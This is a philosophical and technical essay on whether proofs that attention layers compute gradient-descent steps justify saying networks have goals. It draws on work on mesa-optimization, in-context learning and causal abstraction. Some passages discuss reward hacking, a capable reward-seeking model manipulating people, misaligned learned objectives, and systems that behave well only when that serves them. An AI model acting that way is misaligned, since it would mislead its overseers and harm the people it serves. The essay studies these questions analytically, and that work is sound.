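# When Showing That a Network's Computation Is Equivalent to Optimization Justifies Attributing Goals to It

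## The inference from optimization to goals

Optimization is a search for an option that raises or lowers an objective, which is a function that gives each option a score. Developers of artificial intelligence use optimization to build neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and image generators. More recently, researchers have shown that some neural network layers compute, while they run, exactly what one step of an optimization algorithm would compute. Some people have concluded that such networks contain optimizers, which makes it easy to conclude that the networks also have goals. Having a goal means behaving in a way that is directed at bringing about some outcome, though accounts differ on what makes behavior directed in that way. Inferring a goal from a proof about a layer's arithmetic takes several steps, which are easy to conflate.

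### Networks, training and gradient descent

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input is numbers that represent the pixels of a picture or the words of a sentence. These pass through a series of layers, each made up of many small units called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a separate adjustable number, called a weight, then adds up the products and passes the result on, usually after one more simple operation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a weight as the strength of a connection between neurons. It gives the example of an image network whose first layers might detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

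A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets a network's weights. It runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the answers are, and changes the weights slightly to make the answers less wrong. The measure of wrongness is called the loss, and the usual way to lower it is gradient descent, which a model with a single weight can illustrate.

Take a program that fits a line to points. The line passes through the origin, so the only thing to choose is its slope, w. There are two points, one at x = 1, y = 2 and the other at x = 2, y = 3. No such line hits both, so the program looks for the slope with the smallest total of squared misses:

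L(w) = (w − 2)² + (2w − 3)²

At w = 0 the loss is 13. The gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as w grows, is 10w − 16. At w = 0 it equals −16, so raising w lowers the loss. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small step size, here 0.05, and subtracts the result from w. The first step moves w to 0.8 and lowers the loss to 3.4. The second gives w = 1.2 and a loss of 1.0, and the third gives w = 1.4 and a loss of 0.4. Each step halves the remaining distance to w = 1.6, where the gradient is zero and the loss reaches 0.2, its minimum for these two points. Training a large network repeats this procedure with billions of weights, and the gradient has one entry for each weight.

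Most leading models today are transformers, which are built around an operation called attention. A transformer treats its input as a row of positions, roughly one per word. An attention layer computes a relevance score for each pair of positions, then updates each position with information from the others, weighted by those scores. This lets a model use a name at the start of a sentence to interpret a pronoun at the end.

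Transformers are also capable of in-context learning. A suitably trained model given the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), then the number 5, can answer 10, although its weights stopped changing when training ended. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* describes this as constructing a new predictor from labeled examples in the input. One proposed explanation is that the layers run an optimization procedure on the examples as the input passes through. This explanation gained support when researchers showed that a simplified attention layer can reproduce a step of gradient descent.

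### Optimized for something, or optimizing for something

If that explanation is right, there are two optimizations. Training happens once, before anyone uses the model, and adjusts the weights. The inner loop is an optimization procedure that runs inside the network while it processes an input. It starts over with each input and doesn't change the weights. The two also have different objectives. In the number-pair task, the training loss is the error on the final answer, averaged over many sets of pairs, while the inner loop's objective would be the error on the few pairs in the current input. Lowering the inner loop's error is a good way to lower the training loss, but they are separate functions, so a claim that the network "optimizes the loss" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which loss.

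Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) built their account in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* on this contrast. They use "purpose" for what a system is optimized to do and "goal" for what it optimizes for, if anything. Every trained network has a purpose. An image classifier's purpose is a low error rate, but they think image classifiers generally do not perform any optimization of their own.

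Filan argues in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* that a thing can make some score much higher than it would otherwise be without optimizing for it. The standard example is a bottle cap. Much more water would escape if the cap were missing or had a hole in it, but Filan thinks the cap is plainly not optimizing, because it is a rigid object and whoever designed it did the optimizing. A cap may be too simple to be a fair test, since "rigid object of a certain shape" describes it better than "optimizer" does, so Filan adds the liver. Nobody thinks livers optimize for money, even though a liver is complicated, its owner's bank balance would be far lower without it, and it is hard to think of anything it could do to raise the balance much further.

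Evolution is an example in which both kinds of optimization occur. Natural selection favors organisms that pass on their genes. According to Hubinger and colleagues, plants carry out heuristics that selection has tuned and do not try to achieve anything. Selection also produced humans, but human brains run optimization of their own, for different ends, as when someone decides not to have children. The paper offers this only as an evocative analogy, but it shows that the objective of the process that built a system is a poor guide to what the system optimizes for, or to whether it optimizes at all.

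*Two notions of a goal* points out that an agent whose training has ended engages in only one of the two activities, optimizing its actions, whereas animals that keep learning do both at once. So a question about a finished network's goals is about what happens when it runs. High scores don't settle that question, since bottle caps and livers also do well by many measures. A claim that the network's computation is an optimization procedure seems to be much better evidence, because it concerns how the network works and not just its results.

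### Three premises

At least some readers took the attention results that way. *Gradient descent in activation space*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sums up the initial excitement as "Finally, an accidental mesa-optimizer in the wild". A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that is itself an optimizer. The essay then explains why the papers disappointed its author. The full argument from such a result to a goal has three premises.

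1. The network's computation matches the steps of an optimizer for some objective L.
2. A system whose computation matches in this way is itself optimizing L.
3. A system that optimizes L has L as its goal.

If all three premises are true, the network has L as its goal. Mathematics and measurement bear mainly on the first premise, an equivalence claim, which says that a network's computation is the same as some optimization procedure. Even for this premise, much depends on what "matches" means. Two computations may agree only in their final answers or also in the steps between, and they may agree on every input or only on inputs of a special kind.

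The second premise moves from describing a system as optimizing to saying that it optimizes. We can describe the bottle cap accurately enough as keeping the water level near its maximum, but that does not make it an optimizer. An equivalence claim is stronger than such a description, but people disagree about how much stronger it must be to show that a system optimizes. Filan wants a definition that can be checked against a program's source code without running the program, but admits to not having one.

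Hubinger and colleagues use "goal" to mean whatever a system optimizes for, so in their vocabulary the third premise needs no defense. That definition is legitimate, but under it "the network has the goal L" means only "the network optimizes L", and anything else people expect of a thing with a goal needs separate support. They write in a footnote that their real concern is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, that they assume internal search gives enough structure to expect coherent objectives, and that search may turn out to be neither necessary nor sufficient. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay on the same problem, describes an agent that searches over its possible actions and picks the ones whose names begin with the letter A. Hardly anyone would call this agent goal-directed, even though it has an objective and searches.

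### What a goal attribution predicts

Above all, people expect a thing with a goal to find new means to the same end when circumstances change. James (1918), in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, illustrated this by comparing iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never pass around its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet if nothing stands between them, but if there is a wall, he climbs it or finds another way around. For James, the difference was that the filings have a fixed path, while the lover has a fixed end. He wrote that with intelligent agents, "altering the conditions changes the activity displayed, but not the end ...".

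When nothing is in the way, Romeo moves toward Juliet much as iron filings move toward a magnet, and two programs can also behave alike while working differently. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One looks ahead through the possible continuations and chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its move in a giant table that covers every position. Suppose both make the same moves under the normal rules. If the rules are then reversed so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly because it works from the rules, while the second loses to almost anyone. Someone could have told the programs apart beforehand by reading their code, but not from any record of ordinary games. This is also the best reason to take equivalence claims seriously as evidence about goals, since knowing the mechanism can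 support predictions about situations that nobody has yet observed.

Hubinger and colleagues give a version with a trained system, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Pursuing the objective "reach something red" would have earned the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, where the agent goes depends on which objective it learned. Safety researchers worry more about an agent that competently heads for the wrong place than about one that gets lost.

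The same reasoning comes up with current AI models that engage in reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how their training scores them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay of December 2025, lists several quite different motivations that this kind of training would favor about equally. According to a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a model that really seeks reward has a reason to get it in inventive ways whenever they become available, and in a very capable model these might include manipulating people. If the same exploits come from a collection of habits, each tuned to the training tasks, the model is unlikely to pursue strategies unlike any in its training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behavior becomes weaker evidence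 as systems grow more capable, because a system with the wrong objective may still behave well when that is useful to it.

Knowing a system's goal is not enough to predict its behavior, which also depends on what the system believes. Romeo, for example, goes where he thinks Juliet is. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) argues that even if an observer assumes an AI system is competent and acts optimally, the system's past behavior only partly determines what it will do in a new environment, because the observer does not know its model of the world. Some researchers also doubt that there is a fact about whether a system has goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that the degree to which a system's behavior is directed at a goal cannot be measured objectively. That conclusion would count against the third premise even if the first two were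 true.

### The line-fitting program again

The program that fitted a line to two points is a convenient test case because every step of it is known. The first premise needs no proof, since the program's computation is gradient descent on L. The second is hard to reject, since Filan counts gradient ascent, the same procedure used to maximize, as an optimization algorithm because each iteration improves the objective a bit. Hubinger and colleagues also count learning algorithms as optimizers. The third premise then implies that this program, which is only a few lines of arithmetic, has the goal of making the squared error small.

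Attributing a goal to this program sounds odd, though not quite absurd. If the slope starts at −40 or at 900, it still ends up at 1.6. Given different points of similar size, the program finds the best slope for those. It can reach the same end by different paths, a little as Romeo would find different ways to reach Juliet.

But if the step size is raised from 0.05 to 0.25, the slope jumps from 0 to 4, then to −2, then to 7, and the loss climbs from 13 to 29 to 65 to 146. A smaller step would fix this immediately, but the program keeps applying the same update and overshoots further each time, much as the filings keep pressing against the card. Even if a programmer added a routine for shortening the step, the existing code would never call it. This counts against a defender of the third premise, who could reply that the program has the goal and lacks only the means.

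The programmer could also add a rule that halves the step whenever the loss rises. The improved program would get past this obstacle, but it would still fail if someone typed the second point as (2, 30) by mistake. It would settle on a slope of 12.4, with a loss of about 135. A person who wanted the line to describe the measurements would go back and check the odd one, but L depends only on the numbers in memory, and a slope of 12.4 minimizes it.

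Anyone who keeps the third premise must therefore either accept goals as narrow as this one or say how many kinds of obstacle a system must be able to get around to count as having a goal. The choice matters for neural networks because showing that a layer matches one step of gradient descent, with the step size fixed in its weights, doesn't show that it can get around more kinds of obstacle than the line-fitting program can.

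## How an attention layer can equal a step of gradient descent

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues gave weights that make a simplified attention layer change its input exactly as one step of gradient descent would. They then trained such layers from scratch and got nearly the same weights. The derivation needs only basic algebra if each example has one input number and one target number, and it shows where each assumption is used.

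### Updating the data instead of the weight

Take a line through the origin again, with slope w, and N example points. The loss is half the average squared miss:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

The symbol Σ means a sum over the examples. The gradient of this loss is the average of each miss multiplied by its input, so a gradient step of size η changes the slope by

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

Suppose the points are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the slope starts at 0 and η is 0.1. The misses are −2 and −4. Multiplying each miss by its input gives −2 and −8, which average −5, so the step raises the slope by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The new line predicts 1.5 at x = 3. The line that fits both points has slope 2 and predicts 6 there, so one step moves the prediction a quarter of the way from 0 to 6.

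An attention layer can't follow this procedure directly, because its weights stay fixed while it runs. It can only change the numbers at each position of its input. But after the step, the miss at point i is (w + Δw)xᵢ − yᵢ = wxᵢ − (yᵢ − Δw·xᵢ). Changing the line's slope by Δw therefore gives the same misses as keeping the line fixed and subtracting Δw·xᵢ from every target. In the example, the targets fall from 2 and 4 to 1.5 and 3. The old line, still flat, misses these new targets by −1.5 and −3, and the new line misses the original targets by the same amounts. In both cases, the loss falls from 5 to about 2.8.

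The same update works for the point whose target is unknown. In place of a target, this point starts with −wx, which is 0 here. The update subtracts Δw·x, leaving −(w + Δw)x. Multiplying this by −1 gives the new line's prediction, (w + Δw)x.

### The matrices

Each position now holds a pair (x, y), called a token. The layer multiplies every token by three weight matrices to get a key, a query and a value. The relevance score between two positions is the dot product of one's key and the other's query. Standard attention passes the scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. Linear self-attention skips softmax. It multiplies each value by its raw score, adds up the products, multiplies the sum by a projection matrix and adds the result to the token.

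For one input number and one target, the matrices of von Oswald and colleagues reduce to the following, where w₀ is the starting slope.

| Matrix | Rows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Key | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | keeps x and drops y |
| Query | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | keeps x and drops y |
| Value | (0, 0) and (w₀, −1) | the miss, w₀x − y |
| Projection | (η/N, 0) and (0, η/N) | scales the total |

With these weights, the layer adds (η/N) Σ (w₀xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢx, which equals −Δw·x, to the second entry of a token whose first entry is x.

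In the example, the token to complete is (3, 0). The keys of the two known points are 1 and 2 and the query is 3, so the scores are 3 and 6. The values are −2 and −4. The total is 3 × (−2) + 6 × (−4) = −30, and the projection multiplies it by 0.1/2 = 0.05 to give −1.5. The token becomes (3, −1.5), and flipping the sign at read-out gives 1.5, the same prediction as before. The same calculation for the other two tokens gives the shifted targets, 1.5 and 3. The layer can make the prediction without computing the new slope, 0.5, as a separate number.

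The construction is the same in principle when the inputs are lists of numbers. The 1 in the key and query matrices becomes an identity matrix, and the scores become dot products.

### What the construction assumes

Exact agreement depends on five assumptions, several of which fail in the transformers behind chatbots.

The layer must have no softmax. With softmax, the scores 3 and 6 would become weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the layer would average the two values to get roughly −3.9. At x = −3 the weights would swap and the average would be about −2.1. A line through the origin has opposite outputs at 3 and −3, but these two averages are both negative, so no rescaling can make them opposite.

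The equivalence requires each input and its target to share a token. In ordinary text, a question and its answer come one after the other, so an earlier layer would have to pair them up. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that an attention layer can do this pairing, then trained a two-layer model on inputs and targets in separate tokens. It reached the loss of one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Just before the loss dropped, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive to the next position, as it would if the layer had begun copying each target into its input's token. This worked only with softmax in the first layer.

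The loss must be squared error, because each example's contribution to the gradient then contains the prediction error, which matrix multiplication can compute from x and y. If the loss were absolute error, the gradient would contain only the sign of the prediction error, which matrix multiplication can't compute.

The starting weight must be near zero, unless the layer ignores the token it is completing. If w₀ is 1, a gradient step gives a slope of 1.25 and a prediction of 3.75 at x = 3. The layer gives the same prediction if it uses only the two known points. If it also uses the unfinished token, now (3, −3), that token adds a spurious miss of 6 and the prediction drops to 1.05. At w₀ = 0 the spurious miss is zero. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024) suggests that this restriction applies to attention on its own. The paper pairs linear attention with a linear version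 of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block of ordinary neurons that follows attention in a standard transformer. The combination can take a gradient step from a learned starting weight and reduces an error that linear attention can't remove on its own.

Finally, the models in these experiments were trained only on regression tasks. Every input was a set of points to fit, and the loss depended only on the prediction for the last point. Learning from examples was therefore the whole task, whereas language models pick up this ability while learning to predict text. The experiments don't show whether pretrained language models do anything similar.

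### What training found

The construction shows that a layer could take a gradient step. To test whether training produces such a layer, von Oswald and colleagues generated random tasks. For each task, they drew ten hidden weights from a bell-shaped distribution centered on zero and ten inputs, each a list of ten numbers between −1 and 1. They computed the targets from these weights and inputs without adding noise. Each training step used a fresh batch of 2,048 tasks. They also built a control layer with weights set by the construction, tuned its step size for low loss, and compared the trained layer with it.

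On 10,000 new tasks, the trained layer's loss was identical to the control's, and its predictions were almost the same. The researchers also compared sensitivities, meaning how much each prediction changes when the input to be completed changes slightly. A linear predictor's sensitivity is its list of fitted weights, so this test compares the fitted models themselves. The sensitivities also matched almost perfectly.

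The researchers pointed out that two systems can agree on all of this and still compute their answers differently, so they also compared the weights. After they corrected for an arbitrary scale factor, the trained matrices visibly matched the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer with the same loss, which would be unlikely if the two layers worked in unrelated ways.

The trained layer and gradient descent also matched where both did badly. The step size is part of the weights, so a layer tuned for small inputs overshoots on large ones. In the worked example, if all the numbers were four times larger, the correct slope would still be 2, but the layer would jump from 0 to 8 and the loss would rise from 80 to 720. When the researchers enlarged the inputs beyond the training range, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse together. Applying the trained layer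 repeatedly made its error grow rapidly, as it did for the control. Once the researchers multiplied both updates by 0.75, both reduced the loss steadily for 50 steps. This supports the equivalence claim, and it also shows that the trained layer, like the line-fitting program, needed someone else to shorten its step.

The result depended on varied training data. When the researchers reused a fixed set of tasks, layers trained on a very small set didn't align with gradient descent, while layers trained on more than about 2,000 tasks aligned almost perfectly.

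### Could a linear layer have done anything else?

After one gradient step from zero, a linear model's prediction for a new input is the sum of the targets, each multiplied by the similarity between its input and the new input. Linear attention computes sums of this form, so the match may seem almost inevitable.

When each example has one input number, a linear attention layer that uses the known points to complete the token (x, 0) can only output x times a linear combination of three totals: Σxᵢ², Σxᵢyᵢ and Σyᵢ². If slopes of w and −w are equally common in training, the first and last totals carry no information about the slope's sign, because they are the same for both slopes, and giving them any weight only adds error. The best output is therefore a multiple of xΣxᵢyᵢ, as is the prediction after one gradient step from zero. Training only has to set the multiplier, which corresponds to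 the step size.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved a general version for inputs of any length, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that is the same in every direction. The ideal predictor for their noisy tasks is ridge regression, which fits a line while penalizing large weights. Ridge regression requires inverting a matrix made from the inputs, which a single linear attention layer cannot do. They first showed that the training loss equals a constant plus the layer's average squared distance from the ridge solution. They then used the symmetry of the data to replace the ridge solution with a multiple of Σyᵢxᵢ, which changes the loss only by another constant. A layer that computes this multiple therefore has the lowest loss possible for such a layer, and computing it is the same as taking one gradient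 step from zero. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that training finds this optimum under an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps and suitable starting weights.

Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the linear targets with nonlinear ones, such as the outputs of random neural networks. The best layer still took one gradient step on the squared error of a linear model. They attribute this to the architecture, which can't exploit more complex patterns in the targets. So the inner objective in these results reflects what the layer can compute at least as much as what the task requires.

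According to *In-Context Learning behaves as a greedy layer-wise gradient descent algorithm*, a single linearized attention layer is equivalent to a gradient step on a specific dataset, with no additional assumptions about the layer's weights. If the equivalence holds for any weights, it is not a result of training. Von Oswald and colleagues note that a single layer starting from zero also performs kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that predicts by adding up known targets in proportion to similarity. People would not ordinarily describe that method as a search for the best line. Von Oswald and colleagues consider the smoothing description limited because it comes from looking at one layer in isolation, and stacked layers can keep lowering the same error.

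The trained weights are the best evidence that the match with gradient descent was not inevitable. When each input has ten numbers, a 10-by-10 block of weights determines how each entry of a known input interacts with each entry of the new one. Most settings of those hundred weights don't give a plain gradient step. Training brought the off-diagonal weights close to zero and made the diagonal weights nearly equal, as the construction requires.

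On some data, training produces a layer that takes a different kind of step. Suppose the inputs have two entries, the second entry has four times the variance of the first, and both correct weights are 1. With many examples, a plain step of size 1 lands near (1, 4). Zhang and colleagues derive this error in general form. No single step size makes both weights correct. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that the best layer for such data takes a preconditioned step, which uses a matrix instead of a single step size and so can move different distances in different directions. The matrix adapts to the spread of the training data and also shortens the step when the input contains few examples.

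The matrix is then fixed, however. Zhang and colleagues found that the trained layer still works under several kinds of change but fails when the input distribution shifts, even if it was trained on various input distributions. Larger nonlinear transformers performed better under such shifts in their experiments.

So the trained weights show which of many possible linear maps results from training. They can't show that training led to optimization rather than some other kind of computation, because a single linear layer can perform only one kind.

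### Deeper networks and GD++

Deeper networks are a harder test because they have more freedom. Stacking the construction K times gives K gradient steps, but a trained K-layer network doesn't match them. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a model that applies the same linear attention layer twice, and it beat two steps of gradient descent. As its performance advantage grew, its fitted weights also moved away from those of gradient descent.

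To restore the fit, they introduced a modified algorithm called GD++. Each GD++ step updates the targets and also replaces every input x with (I − γXXᵀ)x, where X is the matrix whose columns are the inputs, I is the identity matrix and γ is a small number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. It helps because gradient descent needs a step size small enough for the steepest direction of the loss, which makes it slow along the flattest one. If the steepness is 4 in one direction and 1 in another, a γ of 0.1 changes these to 1.44 and 0.81. The ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8, so one step size suits both directions much better.

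With γ included, the fit to the two-step model was again nearly perfect, and averaging the trained weights with a GD++ construction worked as it had for one layer. A network with five different layers also matched GD++ closely, but only with a separate step size and γ for each layer, ten parameters in all. In that case, simply averaging the weights raised the loss.

The match with GD++ is open to suspicion because GD++ was introduced after gradient descent had failed to fit, and an algorithm with adjustable parameters is easier to fit than one without. The match is more convincing because the researchers tuned the parameters to lower the loss on the tasks, not to imitate the network, and because Ahn and colleagues later arrived at GD++ from theory. They analyzed the training loss of a multi-layer linear transformer and found a critical point (a setting of the weights where the training gradient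 is zero) at which the network runs a preconditioned version of GD++. If the data vary equally in all directions, this version is GD++ itself. When they trained three-layer networks, the weights approached this point and the loss approached zero.

Their analysis also explains why GD++ doesn't show up in single-layer models. Only a later layer can use the changed inputs, so the training loss doesn't depend on how the last layer changes them. But their theorem for deep networks is weaker than the one for a single layer, because it doesn't show that this critical point is the best one. They also prove that the loss can have several critical points.

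Adding the other parts of a real transformer made the match even less exact. Von Oswald and colleagues placed an MLP before the attention layer and trained the combination to fit sine waves from ten points each. The MLP can turn a curve-fitting problem into a linear one by computing suitable features. The result closely but not exactly matched an MLP trained together with one gradient step on its outputs.

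A single softmax layer couldn't reach the loss of gradient descent. Adding a second attention head, which is another set of key, query and value matrices working in parallel, helped a lot. For small scores, softmax behaves roughly like the raw score plus an unwanted constant, which a second head can subtract. The trained weights showed this cancellation, but the loss still fell short of gradient descent. Layer normalization, a standard step that rescales the numbers at each position, worsened both the loss and the match with gradient descent.

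*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, an independent study, used standard transformers from the start. It gives its own proof that a transformer can take a gradient step, but its construction needs a chain of nine elementary operations to process one example, each of which a single layer can carry out. Its experiments compared trained transformers with several textbook methods on problems with eight input numbers. One-layer models came closest to a single gradient step, though the fit was poor in absolute terms. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares, which solves directly for the linear fit with the smallest total squared error.

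That study also looked for intermediate results using probes, small models trained to read a given quantity from a network's internal numbers. In a 16-layer transformer, probes could recover the total Σyᵢxᵢ from around layer 7 and the fitted weights from around layer 12, which is the order in which the known algorithms would compute them. But the network encoded both quantities nonlinearly, unlike the study's own constructions, and both gradient descent and direct solution methods use Σyᵢxᵢ. The probes therefore suggest that the network solves a regression problem internally, but they don't show which algorithm it uses.

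### From fitting points to predicting sequences

All these models were trained on explicit sets of examples. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) studies transformers trained only to predict the next element of a sequence, which is closer to how language models learn. In the simplest sequences, each element is a list of numbers, and a hidden matrix specific to that sequence turns it into the next element. To predict well, a model has to infer the matrix from the elements it has received. Each element and its successor form an example, so the inner loop's loss is the squared error over all the transitions so far.

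As in the earlier single-layer result, a linear attention layer with suitable weights can take one gradient step on this loss at every point in the sequence at once. Trained layers did so almost exactly, and the researchers could fit the layers' outputs perfectly by allowing a learned step size and a learned starting matrix instead of a starting weight of zero.

Deep linear networks were harder to explain. The researchers compressed each attention head from 3,200 parameters to 16 with almost no loss of accuracy, but found the compressed formula difficult to interpret as optimization. They then used probes and found that estimates of the next element improved in later layers. Several steps of optimization would produce this pattern, but one would also expect it from any network whose layers build on each other. More specific evidence came from probing for inputs corrected by an approximate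 matrix inverse. Their proposed algorithm needs these corrected inputs, which also became easier to read with depth.

The researchers also tested standard transformers with softmax. They trained a linear attention layer to imitate one softmax layer, then swapped it in. When the lists of numbers were long enough, the loss barely changed when they replaced any layer except the first, which needs softmax to pair up neighboring elements.

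That pairing caused errors when the researchers gave the sequence-trained models ordinary regression examples in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The models improved with more examples, even though they hadn't been trained on this task, but they did worse than the best method. The first layer paired every element with its successor, so it also paired y₁ with x₂ as if one predicted the other. A least-squares solver given the same false pairs produced a similar error curve, including a brief rise at the beginning. An account of the mechanism that explains a model's errors as well as its successes is more useful than one that only matches its average loss.

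The evidence still comes from small models and artificial data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning* (2023), a talk about this work, von Oswald said the group had studied its hypothesis "only on a very, very toyish setting" and not really in language models.

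## What "equivalent" can mean, and when it says nothing

Researchers have chosen weights by hand that make an attention layer perform a gradient step, and they have also found trained weights that nearly match the hand-chosen ones. They call both results equivalence, but the two support very different predictions. A program small enough to check by hand shows how much the meaning of "equivalence" can vary.

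### Five grades of equivalence

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a comparison program as an example because psychologists give children and chimpanzees a similar task, judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The program takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, recording 1 for yes and 0 for no. It outputs 1 if the two results are equal and 0 if they differ. For inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, both pairs match, so the output is 1. For 1, 0, 0, 0, only the second pair matches, so the output is 0.

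Someone who claims that a neural network is equivalent to the comparison program could mean any of five things. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| What matches | Evidence needed | What it allows one to predict |
|---|---|---|
| The network would match if it had certain weights | A construction | What the architecture can do |
| Outputs, on inputs like those in training | Tests on new inputs from the same source | Outputs on more inputs of that sort |
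| Outputs, on all inputs | An exhaustive check, or a proof about the trained weights | Outputs on any input of the stated kind |
| Intermediate results too | Readings of internal activity, for example with probes | What the network has worked out partway through |
| Responses to changes in the intermediate results | Interventions inside the network | What happens when part of the computation changes |

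One example is enough to establish the first grade of equivalence. Geiger and colleagues build a network in which one unit computes how far the first input exceeds the second, and another computes how far the second exceeds the first, with negative results set to zero. The two units are equal only when the inputs are equal, so together they encode the result of the first comparison. Another two units encode the result of the second. This construction does not show what weights training would produce.

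A trained network could reach the second grade with a shortcut. If the last two inputs were equal in every training example, a network that checked only the first two would always be right in training. But it would give the wrong answer for 1, 1, 0, 1.

Even a network that is right on all sixteen inputs may work differently from the comparison program. The comparison program outputs 1 exactly when the number of 1s is even, so a program that adds the inputs and checks whether the total is even gives the same output on all sixteen. Their outputs can differ if the inputs can also be 2. For 2, 0, 1, 1, the comparison program finds one mismatched pair and one matched pair, so it outputs 0. The total is 4, so the adding program outputs 1. As with the two tic-tac-toe programs, no test under the original conditions could have revealed this difference.

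Geiger and colleagues also describe a program that reaches the fourth grade but not the fifth. It stores the result of the first comparison, then computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. An observer can still recover both comparisons, because the first is stored and the second is 1 exactly when the stored result equals the final answer. But changing the stored result doesn't change the output.

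An interchange intervention detects this. The experimenter runs the system on one input, saves an intermediate result, and inserts it into a run on another input. In the comparison program, the first comparison gives 0 for the inputs 1, 0, 0, 0. Inserting that 0 into a run on 1, 1, 0, 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. In the program that ignores its stored result, the output stays at 1.

Geiger and colleagues use a general version of this test to define what it takes for a network to implement a program. One map, τ, translates the network's states into the program's states. Another, ω, translates changes to the network into changes to the program. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted change i,

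τ(Run(network with change i)) = Run(program with change ω(i))

The condition is that changing the network and translating the result gives the same state as translating the change and running the program with it. Two extreme cases meet this condition trivially. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) notes that a network's input-output pairs already form a causal abstraction of it, with two variables and no steps between them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is an interpretation of itself. The informative cases lie between these, where the program has intermediate steps but is simpler than the network.

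The hand-built attention layer reaches the fifth grade of equivalence for some quantities but not others. In the example with the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the layer's values were the misses, −2 and −4. If an experimenter sets the second miss to 0, the layer's total becomes 3 × (−2) = −6, and its prediction at x = 3 falls from 1.5 to 0.3. The same change in gradient descent gives a new slope of 0.1, and so the same prediction of 0.3. But gradient descent computes the new slope as a separate number and the layer doesn't, so an experimenter can't intervene on the slope inside the layer. Anyone claiming equivalence at this grade therefore has to specify which intermediate quantities the claim covers.

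### Objectives that fit anything

None of these grades restricts what the network is equivalent to. Anyone who claims that a network is equivalent to an optimization procedure has to specify the objective, and some objectives would make the claim true of every network.

For any function f and any input x, the output f(x) is the value of y that minimizes (y − f(x))². Gradient descent can find it in one step, because the gradient is 2(y − f(x)) and a step of size 1/2 reaches f(x) from any starting point. Every layer of every network is therefore equivalent to one gradient step on some objective, even if its weights are random.

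The formula alone doesn't show that the claim is empty. The loss of the line-fitting program can be written in the same form, as 5(w − 1.6)² + 0.2. But we can work out that loss from the two data points before knowing that the best slope is 1.6, and if one of the points moves, we can recalculate the loss and use it to predict the new slope. We can't use (y − f(x))² to predict the network's output, because we have to run f on each new input before we can write the objective down.

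Behavior has the same problem. Several theorems in decision theory, called coherence theorems, show that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximizes expected utility. Utility is a numerical score for outcomes, and expected utility is its average, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Some people concluded that any sufficiently intelligent AI system would have goals, and would therefore seek resources and protect itself. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that this doesn't follow. Ronny Fernandez sets out Shah's argument as follows in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*:

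1. Any behavior maximizes some utility function.
2. Not all behavior is goal-directed.
3. So a system's behavior can maximize some utility function without being goal-directed.

The first premise depends on constructing a utility function from the system's actual behavior. At each step, the function assigns 1 if the system does what it would in fact do given everything that has happened so far, and 0 if it does anything else. The actual behavior therefore scores 1 at every step. If different behavior could achieve a higher total by keeping the system running longer, the function can assign 0 to every step after the first departure.

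This works only if utility can depend on whole histories and actions. Suppose instead that it can depend only on a robot's location. The robot keeps moving from A to B to C and back to A, although it could always stay put. B must then score at least as high as A, C at least as high as B, and A at least as high as C. So all three must score equally, and a function that scores them equally would fit any other route as well. Restricting what an objective may depend on can therefore turn an empty claim into one that evidence can count against.

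The second premise rests on intuitions about examples, since Shah doesn't formally define goal-directed behavior. His main example is a robot that just twitches. It isn't trying to twitch for as long as possible, a goal that could give it a reason to guard its power supply. If making exactly those twitches counted as the robot's goal, every behavior would be goal-directed, and knowing that a system had a goal would rule out no behavior. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the dispute isn't just about words. Not all behavior is dangerous, so a notion of goal-directedness that fits all behavior can't imply danger.

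The same reasoning applies to network layers. Every layer takes a gradient step on some objective, but not every layer has a goal, so taking such a step can't be enough for having a goal.

### How far Shah's argument reaches

Fernandez and Grace both accept the logic of this argument, but think that it misses something important.

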